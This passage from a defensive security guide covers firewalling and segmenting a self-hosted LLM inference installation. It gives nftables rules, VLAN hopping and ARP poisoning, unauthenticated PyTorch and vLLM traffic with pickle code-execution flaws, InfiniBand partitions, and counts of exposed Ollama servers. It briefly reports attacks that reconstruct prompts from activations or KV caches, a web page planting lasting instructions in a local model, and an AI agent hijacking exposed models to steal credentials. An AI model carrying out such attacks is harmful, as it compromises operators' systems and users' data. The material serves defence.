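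    # Two administrators log in to the bastion
    iifname "office" ip saddr { 10.10.0.21, 10.10.0.22 } ip daddr 10.20.60.10 tcp dport 22 accept

    # The harness sends prompts to llama.cpp
    iifname "harness" ip daddr 10.20.10.10 tcp dport 8080 accept

    # The harness runs commands on the tool machine
    iifname "harness" ip daddr 10.20.30.10 tcp dport 22 accept

    # Machines send their records to the log host
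    iifname { "model", "harness", "tools", "mirror", "admin" } ip daddr 10.20.40.10 tcp dport 6514 accept

    # Machines fetch packages and model files from the mirror
    iifname { "model", "harness", "tools", "logs", "admin" } ip daddr 10.20.50.10 tcp dport 443 accept

    # The mirror downloads through the office's web proxy
    iifname "mirror" ip daddr 10.10.0.8 tcp dport 3128 accept

    # The bastion maintains the other machines
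    iifname "admin" ip saddr 10.20.60.10 ip daddr { 10.20.10.10, 10.20.20.10, 10.20.30.10, 10.20.40.10, 10.20.50.10 } tcp dport 22 accept

    # Record everything else; the policy above drops it
    counter log prefix "refused: "
  }

  # Packets addressed to the firewall itself
  chain input {
    type filter hook input priority filter; policy drop;
    iif "lo" accept
    ct state established,related accept
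    iifname "admin" ip saddr 10.20.60.10 tcp dport 22 accept
    counter log prefix "refused: "
  }
}
```

In each rule, `iifname` is the interface the packet arrives on, `saddr` and `daddr` are the source and destination addresses, and `dport` is the destination port. Naming the interface stops an office machine from matching the bastion's rule by forging the bastion's source address, because its packets still arrive on `office`.

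The rules are slightly narrower than the table. Each rule names a single destination machine where the table names a zone, so a new machine in the model zone gets no connections until somebody adds it to the rules. The administration zone also contains the hypervisors' control pages, but only the bastion may use SSH to reach the other zones. The table covers only connections between zones, so the `input` chain covers connections to the firewall itself, which accepts logins only from the bastion. No rule limits connections that the firewall starts, so it can send its own records to the log host.

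### One packet that passes and one that doesn't

When the harness sends a prompt, the first packet travels like this:

1. The harness addresses it from port 51544 to port 8080 on 10.20.10.10 and hands it to its gateway, the firewall's address in VLAN 20.
2. The virtual switch on the second server adds the tag 20, and the physical switch carries the frame to the firewall.
3. The firewall removes the tag and sees a packet on the interface `harness`. The packet belongs to no open connection, so the firewall goes through the rules. The one for prompts matches, and the firewall accepts the packet and adds the connection to its list.
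4. The packet continues with the tag 10. The virtual switch on the GPU server removes the tag and delivers the packet to the model server.
5. The answer comes back from port 8080 to port 51544. The firewall finds the connection on its list and accepts the packet without checking the rules for individual zones. It treats the rest of the prompt and the reply the same way.

Suppose an intruder on the model server tries to log in to the harness by SSH. The packet arrives on the interface `model`, addressed to port 22 on 10.20.20.10. It doesn't belong to an open connection, and the firewall accepts new connections from `model` only to the log host and the mirror. The last line of the chain therefore logs the packet, and the policy drops it. The firewall sends no reply, so the intruder's SSH client waits until it times out. The model server has no legitimate reason to contact the harness, so even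 one such log entry is worth investigating.

### How the separation fails

CISA advises organisations to learn how an adversary could bypass their segmentation, so that they can at least monitor any bypass they can't block. With VLANs and a firewall, most bypasses start with a configuration mistake.

VLAN hopping means sending frames into another VLAN without going through the router. *VLAN Hopping and Mitigation*, an article from the security company LevelBlue, describes two methods. One abuses a Cisco feature that lets two devices negotiate a trunk. If a switch port is in "dynamic desirable", "dynamic auto" or "trunk" mode, an attacker's computer can send the negotiation message itself, get a trunk and join every VLAN that the trunk carries.

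The fix is to make every port that leads to an ordinary machine an access port and to turn off trunk negotiation on all ports. A US defence configuration rule, reproduced on the site ATO Pathways, requires access mode on all user-facing or untrusted ports. Administrators should also disable unused ports and limit each trunk to the VLANs its server needs, which for the GPU server are only VLANs 10 and 60. An intruder who escapes from the model server's VM to the host can write any tag, but the switch will discard frames tagged for the other four zones.

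The other method is double tagging. An attacker whose machine is in a trunk's native VLAN sends a frame with two tags, the native VLAN's number on the outside and the target VLAN's number inside. The first switch removes the outer tag and sends the frame across the trunk. The next switch finds the inner tag and delivers the frame to the target's VLAN. LevelBlue explains that the attack works in only one direction, because the target's replies can't come back the same way. The attacker therefore can't complete a TCP connection, but a single packet might be enough to exploit a flaw in a program that uses UDP, which doesn't require a connection.

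Double tagging is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. When the network instructor Molenaar tried it on a Cisco 3560 in *VLAN Hopping*, the switch rejected the frame. Other switches may accept it, but giving every trunk a native VLAN that no machine uses, such as 999, prevents the attack at no cost. ATO Pathways also lists rules to this effect.

A forgotten second network card is probably more dangerous than either kind of VLAN hopping, because it gives an intruder an ordinary two-way connection that bypasses the firewall. NSA calls this a backdoor connection and recommends checking that all of a device's network interfaces are at similar security levels. If the tool machine moves to a spare desktop, for example, that desktop may have Wi-Fi and a saved office password. Most servers also contain a small management computer that runs independently of the main operating system. It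 has its own network port and can switch the server on and off and install an operating system. In the example, that port belongs in VLAN 60. The fix for other extra interfaces is to list every interface on every machine and remove the ones that aren't needed, or disable them in the firmware.

IPv6 traffic can bypass firewall rules written only for IPv4. Most operating systems enable IPv6 by default and give themselves an address automatically. The older Linux tool iptables filters only IPv4, and a separate program filters IPv6, so an administrator can write a complete set of iptables rules and still leave IPv6 open. The word `inet` in the example's table makes nftables apply the table to both protocols. Since every rule that accepts a new connection between zones matches IPv4 addresses, the firewall drops all IPv6 traffic between them. IPv6 routing should also be off on the firewall, in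 case somebody later removes the rules.

Traffic between machines in the same VLAN doesn't pass through the firewall, because the switch delivers it directly. Most zones in the example have one machine, so this matters mainly in the administration zone. An intruder who escapes to the GPU server's host is in VLAN 60 with the bastion and the other hypervisor. The intruder could even take over the bastion's address, but would still need its SSH key to log in to the other machines. Many switches can isolate ports within a VLAN, so that each machine can reach the firewall but not its neighbours. In the administration zone, the bastion still has to reach the control pages, so each hypervisor needs a local firewall that accepts connections only from the bastion, and a login that the other hypervisor doesn't share.

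Temporary rules cause trouble long after the emergency that produced them. Somebody opens all ports between two zones on a Friday evening to find a fault, the system works again, and the rule stays. A comment with a name and an end date helps, but nftables can also enforce the date. The administrator adds a set called `temporary` whose entries can expire, and a rule that accepts whatever the set lists. This command then opens SSH from the harness to the model server for two hours:

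```
nft add element inet zones temporary '{ 10.20.20.10 . 10.20.10.10 . 22 timeout 2h }'
```

When the entry expires, the firewall refuses new connections but keeps accepting packets from any that are still open. The administrator has to close those separately.

Firewall rules can also be too permissive from the start. EHO Musings' *AI Inference Server Bring-Up* (2026) describes a home server with two graphics cards, placed in its own VLAN. Its owner blocked all traffic between the server and the trusted machines in the house, except remote desktop from one laptop and connections to Ollama's port 11434 from approved devices. The design is sensible, but the server may connect to anything on the internet, so an intruder who gets in through Ollama could send out every prompt. The owner needs to download software, and without a mirror the easiest way is to allow all outbound connections.

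A second set of rules on each machine catches some of these mistakes. If the model server's own firewall accepts connections to port 8080 only from 10.20.20.10, an overly broad rule on the central firewall does less harm. The local firewall can't reliably protect other machines from a compromised model server, because an intruder with root access there can turn it off. Limits on outbound traffic are better set at the virtual switch, where some hypervisors can filter each VM's traffic and the guest can't change the rules.

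### NVIDIA's firewall policy for a confidential model server

NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential VMs includes a firewall policy useful for comparison. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* lists the connections for the VM that runs the model, which corresponds to the example's model server.

| | NVIDIA's confidential VM | Model server in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound requests | HTTPS from an approved gateway or service subnet | Port 8080 from the harness |
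| Administration | No SSH; operators replace the VM's image | SSH from the bastion |
| Required outbound connections | Attestation verifier and key service | Log host |
| Software and model files | Optional connection to an approved store | Mirror |
| Reports to the model's owner | Licensing or telemetry, if the contract allows | None |
| Other internet access | Denied | Denied |

Both policies accept requests from only one approved source, limit outbound connections to a short list, and block general internet access. NVIDIA's is looser on outbound traffic because another company owns the model. If an outside service's addresses change often, the firewall has to filter by name.

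NVIDIA is stricter in banning SSH. Cluster administrators cannot enter the VM, install programs in it or read logs that contain prompts. To change something, they build a new image and start the VM from it, or use an emergency procedure that does not expose the model owner's secrets. The example could also ban SSH to its model server, because administrators can already replace that VM through the hypervisor. Someone who stole a bastion login would then have one less machine to log in to. However, every small change would require a new image, which is annoying in the first weeks, when settings change daily. An organisation might allow SSH at first and delete the firewall rule that permits it once the server's settings are stable.

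### What official guidance asks for

The closest guidance for this kind of system is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. The example follows its recommendations to protect the boundary between the AI system and the rest of the organisation's IT, run models in hardened containers or VMs, and configure firewalls with allowlists.

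The agencies also want storage for model weights to be "aggressively" isolated, for example in a separate, highly restricted zone. Freely downloadable weights don't need that much protection, but a model the organisation has trained on its own documents may need it.

NSA also recommends having a way to disconnect all inbound connections to the AI system in a major incident. In the example, the command `ip link set model down` would do this by turning off the firewall's `model` interface. Deleting the rule for port 8080 would not be enough, because connections that were already open would continue. Turning off the interface would also block the model server's log records, so an administrator who wants to watch the intruder needs a narrower method.

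CISA's 2025 guidance suggests segmenting one application or environment at a time by finding out what it depends on, writing the rules and testing them before enforcing them. During the test, the firewall can run in a permissive mode that reports violations without blocking them. In nftables, this means changing the `forward` chain's policy from `drop` to `accept` for a few weeks and reading the log lines marked "refused". This is worth doing for a system that people already depend on, but it leaves the system unprotected for those weeks, and somebody reading the log in a hurry may mistake an intruder's connections for a forgotten dependency. A new installation can block from the first day, because a missing rule would only delay the launch.

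CISA admits that small segments are harder to develop and maintain than large ones. The extra work seems manageable for six zones and eight rows of permitted connections, but it would be less so if every team added its own harness and tools.

In NIST's guidance for computing clusters, Guo and colleagues recommend stronger separation than VLANs provide. They divide a cluster into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. Only the access zone, like the harness in the example, connects directly to outside networks. They highly recommend several physical networks, including one reserved for administrators and the servers' management computers. If one network fails, administrators can use another to find the fault. The advice is for much larger systems, but it's relevant here because NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft follow-up, lists large-scale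 AI training as a use of such clusters.

The example uses the same switches for all six zones, so one wrong setting could join zones that should be separate. Six physical networks would be excessive, but a small second switch for the administration zone is cheap and would keep the hypervisors' control pages off the shared equipment. Guo and colleagues also warn that a proxy giving private machines access to the internet is itself a security risk. In the example, only the mirror may use one.

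### The zero-trust objection

Some security specialists would object to the whole approach because it seems to grant trust by network position. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) state in *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's standard text on the subject, that network location alone implies no trust, so a request from inside an organisation's network must meet the same security requirements as one from outside. They compare a traditional network to an airport, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint mix freely at the gates with employees and crew, and everyone counts as trusted. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible.

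This criticism fairly applies to the example's firewall, which identifies machines by interface and address and cannot distinguish an intruder's program on the harness from the harness program. Its identification of the two administrators' computers is even weaker. An intruder on the same part of the office network could give a laptop one of their addresses while the real computer is off, and the firewall would let the laptop contact the bastion. The bastion would still keep the intruder out by requiring an SSH key.

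But authentication can fail too, and segmentation then limits the damage. Anyone who can connect to a service can try to exploit a flaw in its login check or in any code that runs before it. Some checks are also incomplete, as with vLLM's API key. An attacker on a machine that can't reach the port can't exploit either weakness. Rose and colleagues themselves note that if a network admits everyone and relies on identity alone, attackers can explore it and overload its services.

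They also list segmentation as one way to build a zero-trust system, and say that a full solution combines it with identity checks. They reject segmentation that can't adapt, and consider stateless firewalls a very poor choice because these are costly to administer and slow to change. The example's fixed rules would not meet their ideal, in which each decision takes account of the user, the device and recent behaviour. For a handful of servers that rarely change, fixed rules are probably good enough if every permitted connection also requires a key, password or certificate.

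### Testing every direction

Trying the connections is the only way to know that the firewall enforces the table. Including the office, the example has seven places to test from, each with six destinations, which makes 42 directions to test. The table below lists the TCP ports that should be reachable.

| From | Model | Harness | Tools | Logs | Mirror | Administration | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
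| Model | – | none | none | 6514 | 443 | none | none |
| Harness | 8080 | – | 22 | 6514 | 443 | none | none |
| Tools | none | none | – | 6514 | 443 | none | none |
| Logs | none | none | none | – | 443 | none | none |
| Mirror | none | none | none | 6514 | – | none | 3128 |
| Administration (bastion) | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22, 6514 | 22, 443 | – | none |
| Office | none | 443 | none | none | none | 22, from two computers | – |

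The firewall should block all traffic in 24 of the 42 directions, but people tend not to test these. The account in EHO Musings includes a test that the approved laptop could reach the server, which a firewall with no rules would also have passed, but no test from a device that the firewall should block.

The scanning program nmap can test the firewall from the tool machine. The command `nmap -Pn -p- 10.20.10.10` tries all 65,535 TCP ports on the model server, and `-Pn` stops nmap from skipping a machine that doesn't answer its first probes. nmap reports each port as open, closed or filtered. A "closed" port still means that the packet got through the firewall, because the model server replied that no program was listening. In this installation, a connection that the firewall refuses should show up as "filtered", which means that nmap got no answer. A machine that is switched off also gives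 no answer, so each "filtered" result needs a matching "refused" line in the firewall's log. Scanning the whole /24 range can find undocumented machines. UDP and IPv6 need separate scans.

For the written record, NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* provides a good model. It lists each test with the expected result and the evidence to keep. One test checks that an approved VM receives a harmless sample key, and most of the others try something that should fail, such as starting a VM from an unapproved image. Most concern attestation, but one covers attempts to get in by SSH, debugging tools or the console, with the denial from the host, guest, firewall or policy as evidence. The same format suits a firewall:

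| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harness sends a prompt to port 8080 on the model server | The model replies | The reply and the time |
| Model server tries port 22 on the harness | No answer | Firewall's "refused" line with both addresses |
| Tool machine scans every port in the model zone | All filtered | Scan output and matching log lines |
| Ordinary office laptop tries port 22 on the bastion | No answer | Firewall's "refused" line |
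| Tool machine sends a frame tagged 60 | The frame never reaches VLAN 60 | Packet capture on the bastion |
| Harness uses a temporary permission after it has expired | No answer | The list of current entries and a "refused" line |

The tests need repeating after every change that could affect a path, such as a new rule, a replaced switch, a hypervisor update or an added machine. CISA recommends making such tests part of the software deployment process and periodically reviewing the whole approach. A script can run the scans every week and report any difference from the table. It should record when it ran and from which addresses, because its scans will fill the firewall's log with refused connections that look like an attack.

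## Traffic between model servers that share one model

The firewall rules above assume a single model server. One server is enough for gpt-oss-120b, whose 63 GB of weights fit on one 96 GB card. A model with 600 GB of weights would not fit on Synacktiv's server even with all four cards it has room for, so two servers would have to share it. They would exchange data for every token they produce, over connections with much weaker protection than the port the harness connects to.

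### What the servers send each other

A language model consists of layers that run one after another. Pipeline parallelism gives each server a block of layers, and each server passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the processors, which then have to exchange their partial results and add them together. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, count two such exchanges per layer for each token, so an 80-layer model needs 160 per token.

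The size of one message is the number of requests in progress, times the tokens per request, times the count of numbers representing each token, times the bytes per number. While the model generates replies, each request contributes one token to each message. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model with eight requests and 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, each message is 128 KB.

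Reading a long prompt creates much more traffic. For one prompt of 32,768 tokens, the same model's activations are 537 MB. Pipeline parallelism sends them between two servers once, which takes about 0.4 seconds on a 10-gigabit link. By Mirzaei and Mitra's formula, tensor parallelism sends half that amount across the link twice per layer, which takes about 34 seconds for 80 layers. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* therefore recommends tensor parallelism among the cards inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

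Some installations also send the KV cache between servers. This cache stores attention data already computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to compute it again. It crosses the network when, for example, one server processes prompts and another generates the replies. Control messages specify which requests each server handles and what data it will receive.

An eavesdropper may be able to turn this traffic back into text. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, reconstructed prompts from the activations of models split by layer, including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. Their attacker could send its own prompts through the system and see the resulting activations. With unlimited queries and some sample text, the attacker recovered over 90% of the prompt. With few queries and no sample text, it usually recovered more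 than half. Activations from early layers leaked more of the prompt than those from later layers.

An eavesdropper can also recover input text from cached attention data. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes one attack in which the attacker runs a copy of the model on guessed inputs until the resulting cache matches the intercepted one. In another, the attacker adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache, and the model outputs the original text. Anyone can download the copy these attacks need if the model is open-weight. The traffic between servers should therefore count as confidential text.

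### PyTorch's missing checks

vLLM calls all communication between its nodes, the servers in one group, "insecure by default" and tells operators to put them on an isolated network. Part of the reason is PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM uses for much of this traffic. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, its distributed features have no authorisation and no encryption, "for performance reasons". They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it. Anyone who can reach them can therefore run code with the rights of the user who started PyTorch. The developers built these features for internal use only and do not count any of this as a vulnerability.

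Speed is a fairly good reason to leave this traffic unencrypted. Mirzaei and Mitra found that communication can already take 30–40% of the time spent generating a reply, and any delay from encryption would recur at every exchange. Speed is a weaker reason to omit authorisation, because two servers could check a shared secret once, when they connect.

Organisations that must encrypt data in transit have to add the encryption themselves. vLLM suggests IPsec, which encrypts packets between machines, or a helper program that encrypts the connections with TLS, using certificates on both sides.

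### The broadcast that anyone could join

CVE-2025-30202, a flaw in vLLM, could expose traffic between model servers to other networks. In a group of vLLM servers, the primary server broadcast control messages to the others through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. It opened the ZeroMQ socket on all its network interfaces, including any that faced other parts of the organisation. Anyone who could connect received everything that the other servers received. An attacker could also slow the primary or stop its broadcasts by opening many connections without reading from them. *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source flaws, lists versions 0.5.2 to 0.8.4 as affected and 0.8.5 as fixed.

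vLLM's developers and Red Hat, which sells Linux and AI software, disagree about the leak. The developers wrote that the data was "not useful to an attacker". They traced the code and found that activations and other large data went through PyTorch, while ZeroMQ carried only descriptions of that data. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* states that a listener could see private queries. Both Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) score the flaw 7.5 out of 10, but for opposite reasons: Red Hat rates the harm to confidentiality as high and to availability as none, and NVD does the reverse.

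The developers have the better evidence, since they show which function sends what and Red Hat doesn't. But their trace follows V0, vLLM's older engine, which was off by default from version 0.8.0, so it is weaker evidence about the last five affected versions. Operators don't need to settle the question, because either kind of harm is reason enough to keep strangers off the port.

vLLM assigned that port's number at random, so a rule blocking only that port would have been hard to write. The default-deny firewall in the example would have blocked it anyway, because other zones could have reached only the ports on the allowlist.

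### A flaw without a fix, and its copies

The servers that received the same broadcast had a worse problem because they decoded some messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle can contain instructions that run while the receiver rebuilds the object, so whoever controls the message can run code on the receiver.

OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026), also known as PYSEC-2026-2017 and CVE-2025-30165, covers vLLM versions 0.5.2 to 0.9.2. The maintainers decided not to fix the flaw, saying that a fix would be "fairly invasive", that only the V0 engine was affected, and that they expected few people to use tensor parallelism across several hosts. They advised anyone who did to make sure the network was secure.

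In this case the secondary servers start the connection to the primary, so a firewall that blocked all new connections to them would not have helped. An intruder on the primary could send each of them a malicious pickle. An attacker elsewhere on the local network could do the same by ARP cache poisoning. The attacker sends false answers about which hardware address belongs to the primary's network address, and the secondary servers then connect to the attacker instead. ARP works only within one VLAN, so this attack requires a machine in the same VLAN as the servers.

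Oligo Security first noticed the same mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found it in several other projects. Its report *ShadowMQ*, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in November, traces how developers copied the code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. For example, the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

| Project | What the developers did |
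|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | Left V0 unfixed; the newer V1 engine does not have the flaw |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Left the flaw in place |

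Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. Most may be unrelated to AI, since many programs use ZeroMQ, but Oligo writes that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. The company sells a product that detects such attacks, but later reports on SGLang support its main finding. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more places where SGLang decoded pickles from untrusted senders. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported another flaw, in a socket that listened on all interfaces by default. It had no patch at the time, and the maintainers had not replied. All three flaws affected only installations with certain optional features turned on. Both notices recommended network segmentation.

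### A back-end network with no way out

The safest option is to run the model on one server, which avoids this traffic. Four cards in one server hold 384 GB, enough for many large models, and one server is easier to secure than two. It still needs its own firewall, because PyTorch may open a port on every network interface even when the model runs on a single machine.

Suppose the example installation adds a second GPU server and runs vLLM on both, with four GPUs in each. Each model server's VM gets two network cards. The "front" card is in the model zone, where the first server keeps its address, 10.20.10.10, and the second gets 10.20.10.11. The "backend" card is in a new network, 10.20.70.0/24, for traffic between the two servers. A single cable can connect two servers, but three or more need a separate switch or at least their own VLAN, such as VLAN 70.

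The central firewall gets no address on this network, so the network has no gateway and no route to the office or the internet. Log hosts, bastions and management ports don't belong there either, because each extra machine gives an attacker another way to reach the servers. Administrators connect through the front card, and the servers send their logs through it.

On the first server, these commands start vLLM and tell it which addresses to use:

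```
export VLLM_HOST_IP=10.20.70.10
export NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME=backend
export GLOO_SOCKET_IFNAME=backend

vllm serve /models/large --host 10.20.10.10 --port 8080 \
  --tensor-parallel-size 4 --pipeline-parallel-size 2 \
  --nnodes 2 --node-rank 0 --master-addr 10.20.70.10
```

The second server sets `VLLM_HOST_IP` to its own address, 10.20.70.11. It also sets `--node-rank 1` and adds `--headless`, so it accepts no requests from the harness.

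These settings are necessary but not sufficient. vLLM's `--kv-ip` option, for example, sets a private address for cache transfers, but in some older versions PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and listened on every interface (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-567*, 2026). Attackers could send a malicious pickle to the listening port and take over the server. PyTorch's developers said the behaviour was intentional, so vLLM worked around it in version 0.8.5.

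Administrators should therefore check with `ss -ltn`, which lists the TCP ports on which a Linux machine is listening. An entry that begins with `0.0.0.0`, `*` or `[::]` is open on all interfaces. Linux also accepts packets for any of its addresses on any of its cards by default, so even a correctly bound port may be reachable from the front. A firewall on the server can close that gap by checking the card as well as the address:

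```
table inet local {
  chain input {
    type filter hook input priority filter; policy drop;
    iif "lo" accept
    ct state established,related accept
    iifname "front" ip saddr 10.20.20.10 tcp dport 8080 accept
    iifname "front" ip saddr 10.20.60.10 tcp dport 22 accept
    iifname "backend" ip saddr 10.20.70.11 accept
  }
}
```

The server also must not forward packets between its two network cards, or it becomes a router into the back-end network. Linux leaves forwarding off by default, but Docker turns it on.

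### InfiniBand, RDMA and partition keys

Ordinary Ethernet is enough for pipeline parallelism between two servers. Tensor parallelism between servers works well only over a fast link such as InfiniBand, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Deployment*. InfiniBand has its own adapters, cables, switches and addresses, so its traffic doesn't pass through an Ethernet firewall or appear in the firewall's logs.

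The firewall on each server doesn't inspect InfiniBand traffic either. InfiniBand uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network adapter reads and writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's kernel, where nftables runs. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses its access controls.

RDMA can also run over Ethernet, where it is called RoCE. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.1 (2025 LTS U1)* says that RoCE version 2 sends data in UDP packets to port 4791. The example's central firewall would block these packets between zones because no rule allows them. Inside the back-end network, however, the local rules above would not filter them, and the Ethernet card's standard traffic counters would not include them. vLLM's detailed logs show which path is in use. `NET/IB/GDRDMA` means InfiniBand with direct access to GPU memory,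 and `NET/Socket` means ordinary TCP, which the local firewall can filter.

On InfiniBand, partitions do roughly what VLANs do on Ethernet. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* explains that the lower 15 bits identify the partition and the top bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. For partition 5, a full member's key is 0x8005 and a limited member's is 0x0005. The receiving adapter accepts a packet only if the partition matches one in its table and at least one of the two machines is a full member, so two limited members can't communicate. The switch next to each machine can make the same check.

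A program called the subnet manager fills in these tables, and applications can't choose a partition outside them. But according to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, the company's management software starts every adapter as a full member of the same default partition, so all of them can communicate. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends making ordinary machines limited members of the default partition and giving each tenant a separate one. In the example, partition 5 would contain only the two model servers, both as full members.

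Partition keys control which machines can communicate, not which ports or programs they use. They do not encrypt the data, which travels in the clear. Partitioning depends on the subnet manager, so an intruder who could impersonate it could change the partitions. To guard against this, NVIDIA's guidelines recommend a secret management key for each port, a list of machines allowed to run the subnet manager, and a setting that stops other machines from sending management packets. An intruder with root access might turn that setting off unless the administrator has locked the adapter's configuration.

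Using InfiniBand can weaken isolation in other ways. vLLM's setup guide suggests starting its container with `--privileged`, which removes most of the restrictions that isolate a container from its host. In the example, the administrator could pass the InfiniBand adapter through to the VM, as with the graphics cards. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that any user on a machine could inject packets into other users' RDMA connections on the same machine, even through an IPsec channel. This is a good reason not to run anything else on a model server.

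### When an intruder controls one node

If an intruder compromises one server, network rules can do little to protect the others, because the servers need the same connections that the intruder would use. vLLM's guide warns that its servers exchange data in a format that can let an attacker on the network run code. Encryption wouldn't help either, since the compromised server has the keys. Even without taking over another server, the intruder could reconstruct prompts from the activations the compromised server receives, or alter its results to change the model's replies, including its tool calls.

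vLLM can use a program called Ray to coordinate several servers. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on every node in it, and vLLM treats the whole cluster as equally trusted. One way of running vLLM on Ray also copies almost all of the main process's environment variables, often including passwords and access tokens, to the other nodes. Administrators can list variables that vLLM should not copy, but keeping secrets out of the environment is safer. The commands above use vLLM's built-in method instead of Ray.

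For security purposes, the group counts as one machine. Two projects that must not have access to each other's prompts need separate groups, each with its own back-end network or partition. If an intruder takes over either server, the central firewall still allows new connections from it only to the log host and the mirror. After a break-in on one server, administrators should rebuild both from clean images and replace every password and key on them.

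## How requests reach the model server

An administrator can isolate the back-end network, but the model server needs at least one port open to receive prompts. Many owners leave that port open to the whole internet. Several research teams have counted these exposed servers and recorded what strangers do to them, which provides good evidence of the risks of running a model server without a firewall.

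### Servers open to the internet

*Ollama in the Wild* covers the longest period, from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. Once a day, a team at Nankai University tried Ollama's default port, 11434, on every public IPv4 address. When a server answered, the team requested its version and list of models but sent no prompts. Collection failed on three days, leaving 362 days of data.

The team found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only about 13,000 on an average day. Of the total, 26.4% appeared on only one day, probably because people had rented cloud servers for short tests. Another 4.4% were open on at least 180 days.

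Few operators updated these servers. For each of five Ollama flaws, the team noted which addresses ran a vulnerable version and checked them again on the last day. Between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the flaw, while 30–65% had disappeared. At most about 8% of the remaining addresses had upgraded. The real rate may be higher, because a server that upgraded and also changed its address would count as gone. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024. It was the last version before the fix for Probllama, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server.

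Other counts are much larger. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted 320,102 open AI services on 20 April 2025, including 155,423 Ollama servers, 6,077 running vLLM and 4,234 running llama.cpp. They took these numbers from FOFA, a search engine for machines on the internet, and sent requests only to a sample. Five days later, the Nankai team got answers from 16,821 Ollama servers, about a ninth of FOFA's count. FOFA probably still listed many servers that had gone offline, so the Nankai figure seems the better estimate of how many were online on a single day.

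An open server soon has visitors. Rapid7 scanned open AI servers on 10 November 2026 and read their lists of models, to which anyone who can reach an Ollama server may add. It found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of 7,675 Ollama servers, or 54.8%, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Some servers had several kinds of trace:

| Trace in the list of models | Servers |
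|---|---|
| Marker names such as `zzvitals-beacon`, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models downloaded from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites | 1,721 |
| The names `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus`, probably small models renamed | 1,190 |
| Encoded file paths, for example to the password file `/etc/shadow` | 55 |

The file paths show what the attackers wanted, but they don't prove that anyone obtained the files. The 54.8% figure probably understates the share of servers with uninvited users, because an intruder can delete an entry, and someone who only runs the owner's models never creates one. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners of those servers had apparently not looked at the list for five months.

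Honeypots are decoy servers that record the requests they receive. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four imitation Ollama servers, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, that ran for 84 days between June and September 2026. They logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most callers only asked what the server was and which models it had. Others tried to start cryptocurrency miners, read files outside the model directory or make the server contact other machines. A typical address sent two or three requests, but one sent 63,690, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

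*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

### Servers that the scans miss

The Nankai scan could not detect servers behind firewalls, home routers or proxies that require a login, or servers on IPv6 or other ports. The example installation would not appear in any of these counts. The scans therefore can't show how many organisations leave a model server open to their whole office, or how often they update it. An owner who sets up a firewall may be more careful about updates, or may neglect them because the server seems safe. Some of the counted servers are probably honeypots, since a good decoy returns the same responses as a real server.

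A server that no scan can detect may still be open to attack. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a web page could reach an Ollama server on the visitor's own computer through DNS rebinding. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server, and the attacker then changes the DNS record to point to an internal address. The browser still treats both as one site and lets the page's script send requests to the internal address. With Ollama, the script could plant lasting instructions in the model. In the example, an employee's browser can't reach port 8080 on the model server under any name.

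Cornelißen warns that ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not block ports that Docker publishes, because Docker sends the traffic past it. Some owners therefore think their server is protected when it isn't. The central firewall in the example is a separate machine, so Docker can't change its rules. To check whether a server is exposed, an owner can request its list of models from outside the network, for instance over a phone's mobile connection. If the list comes back, the port is open.

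### What an API key leaves open

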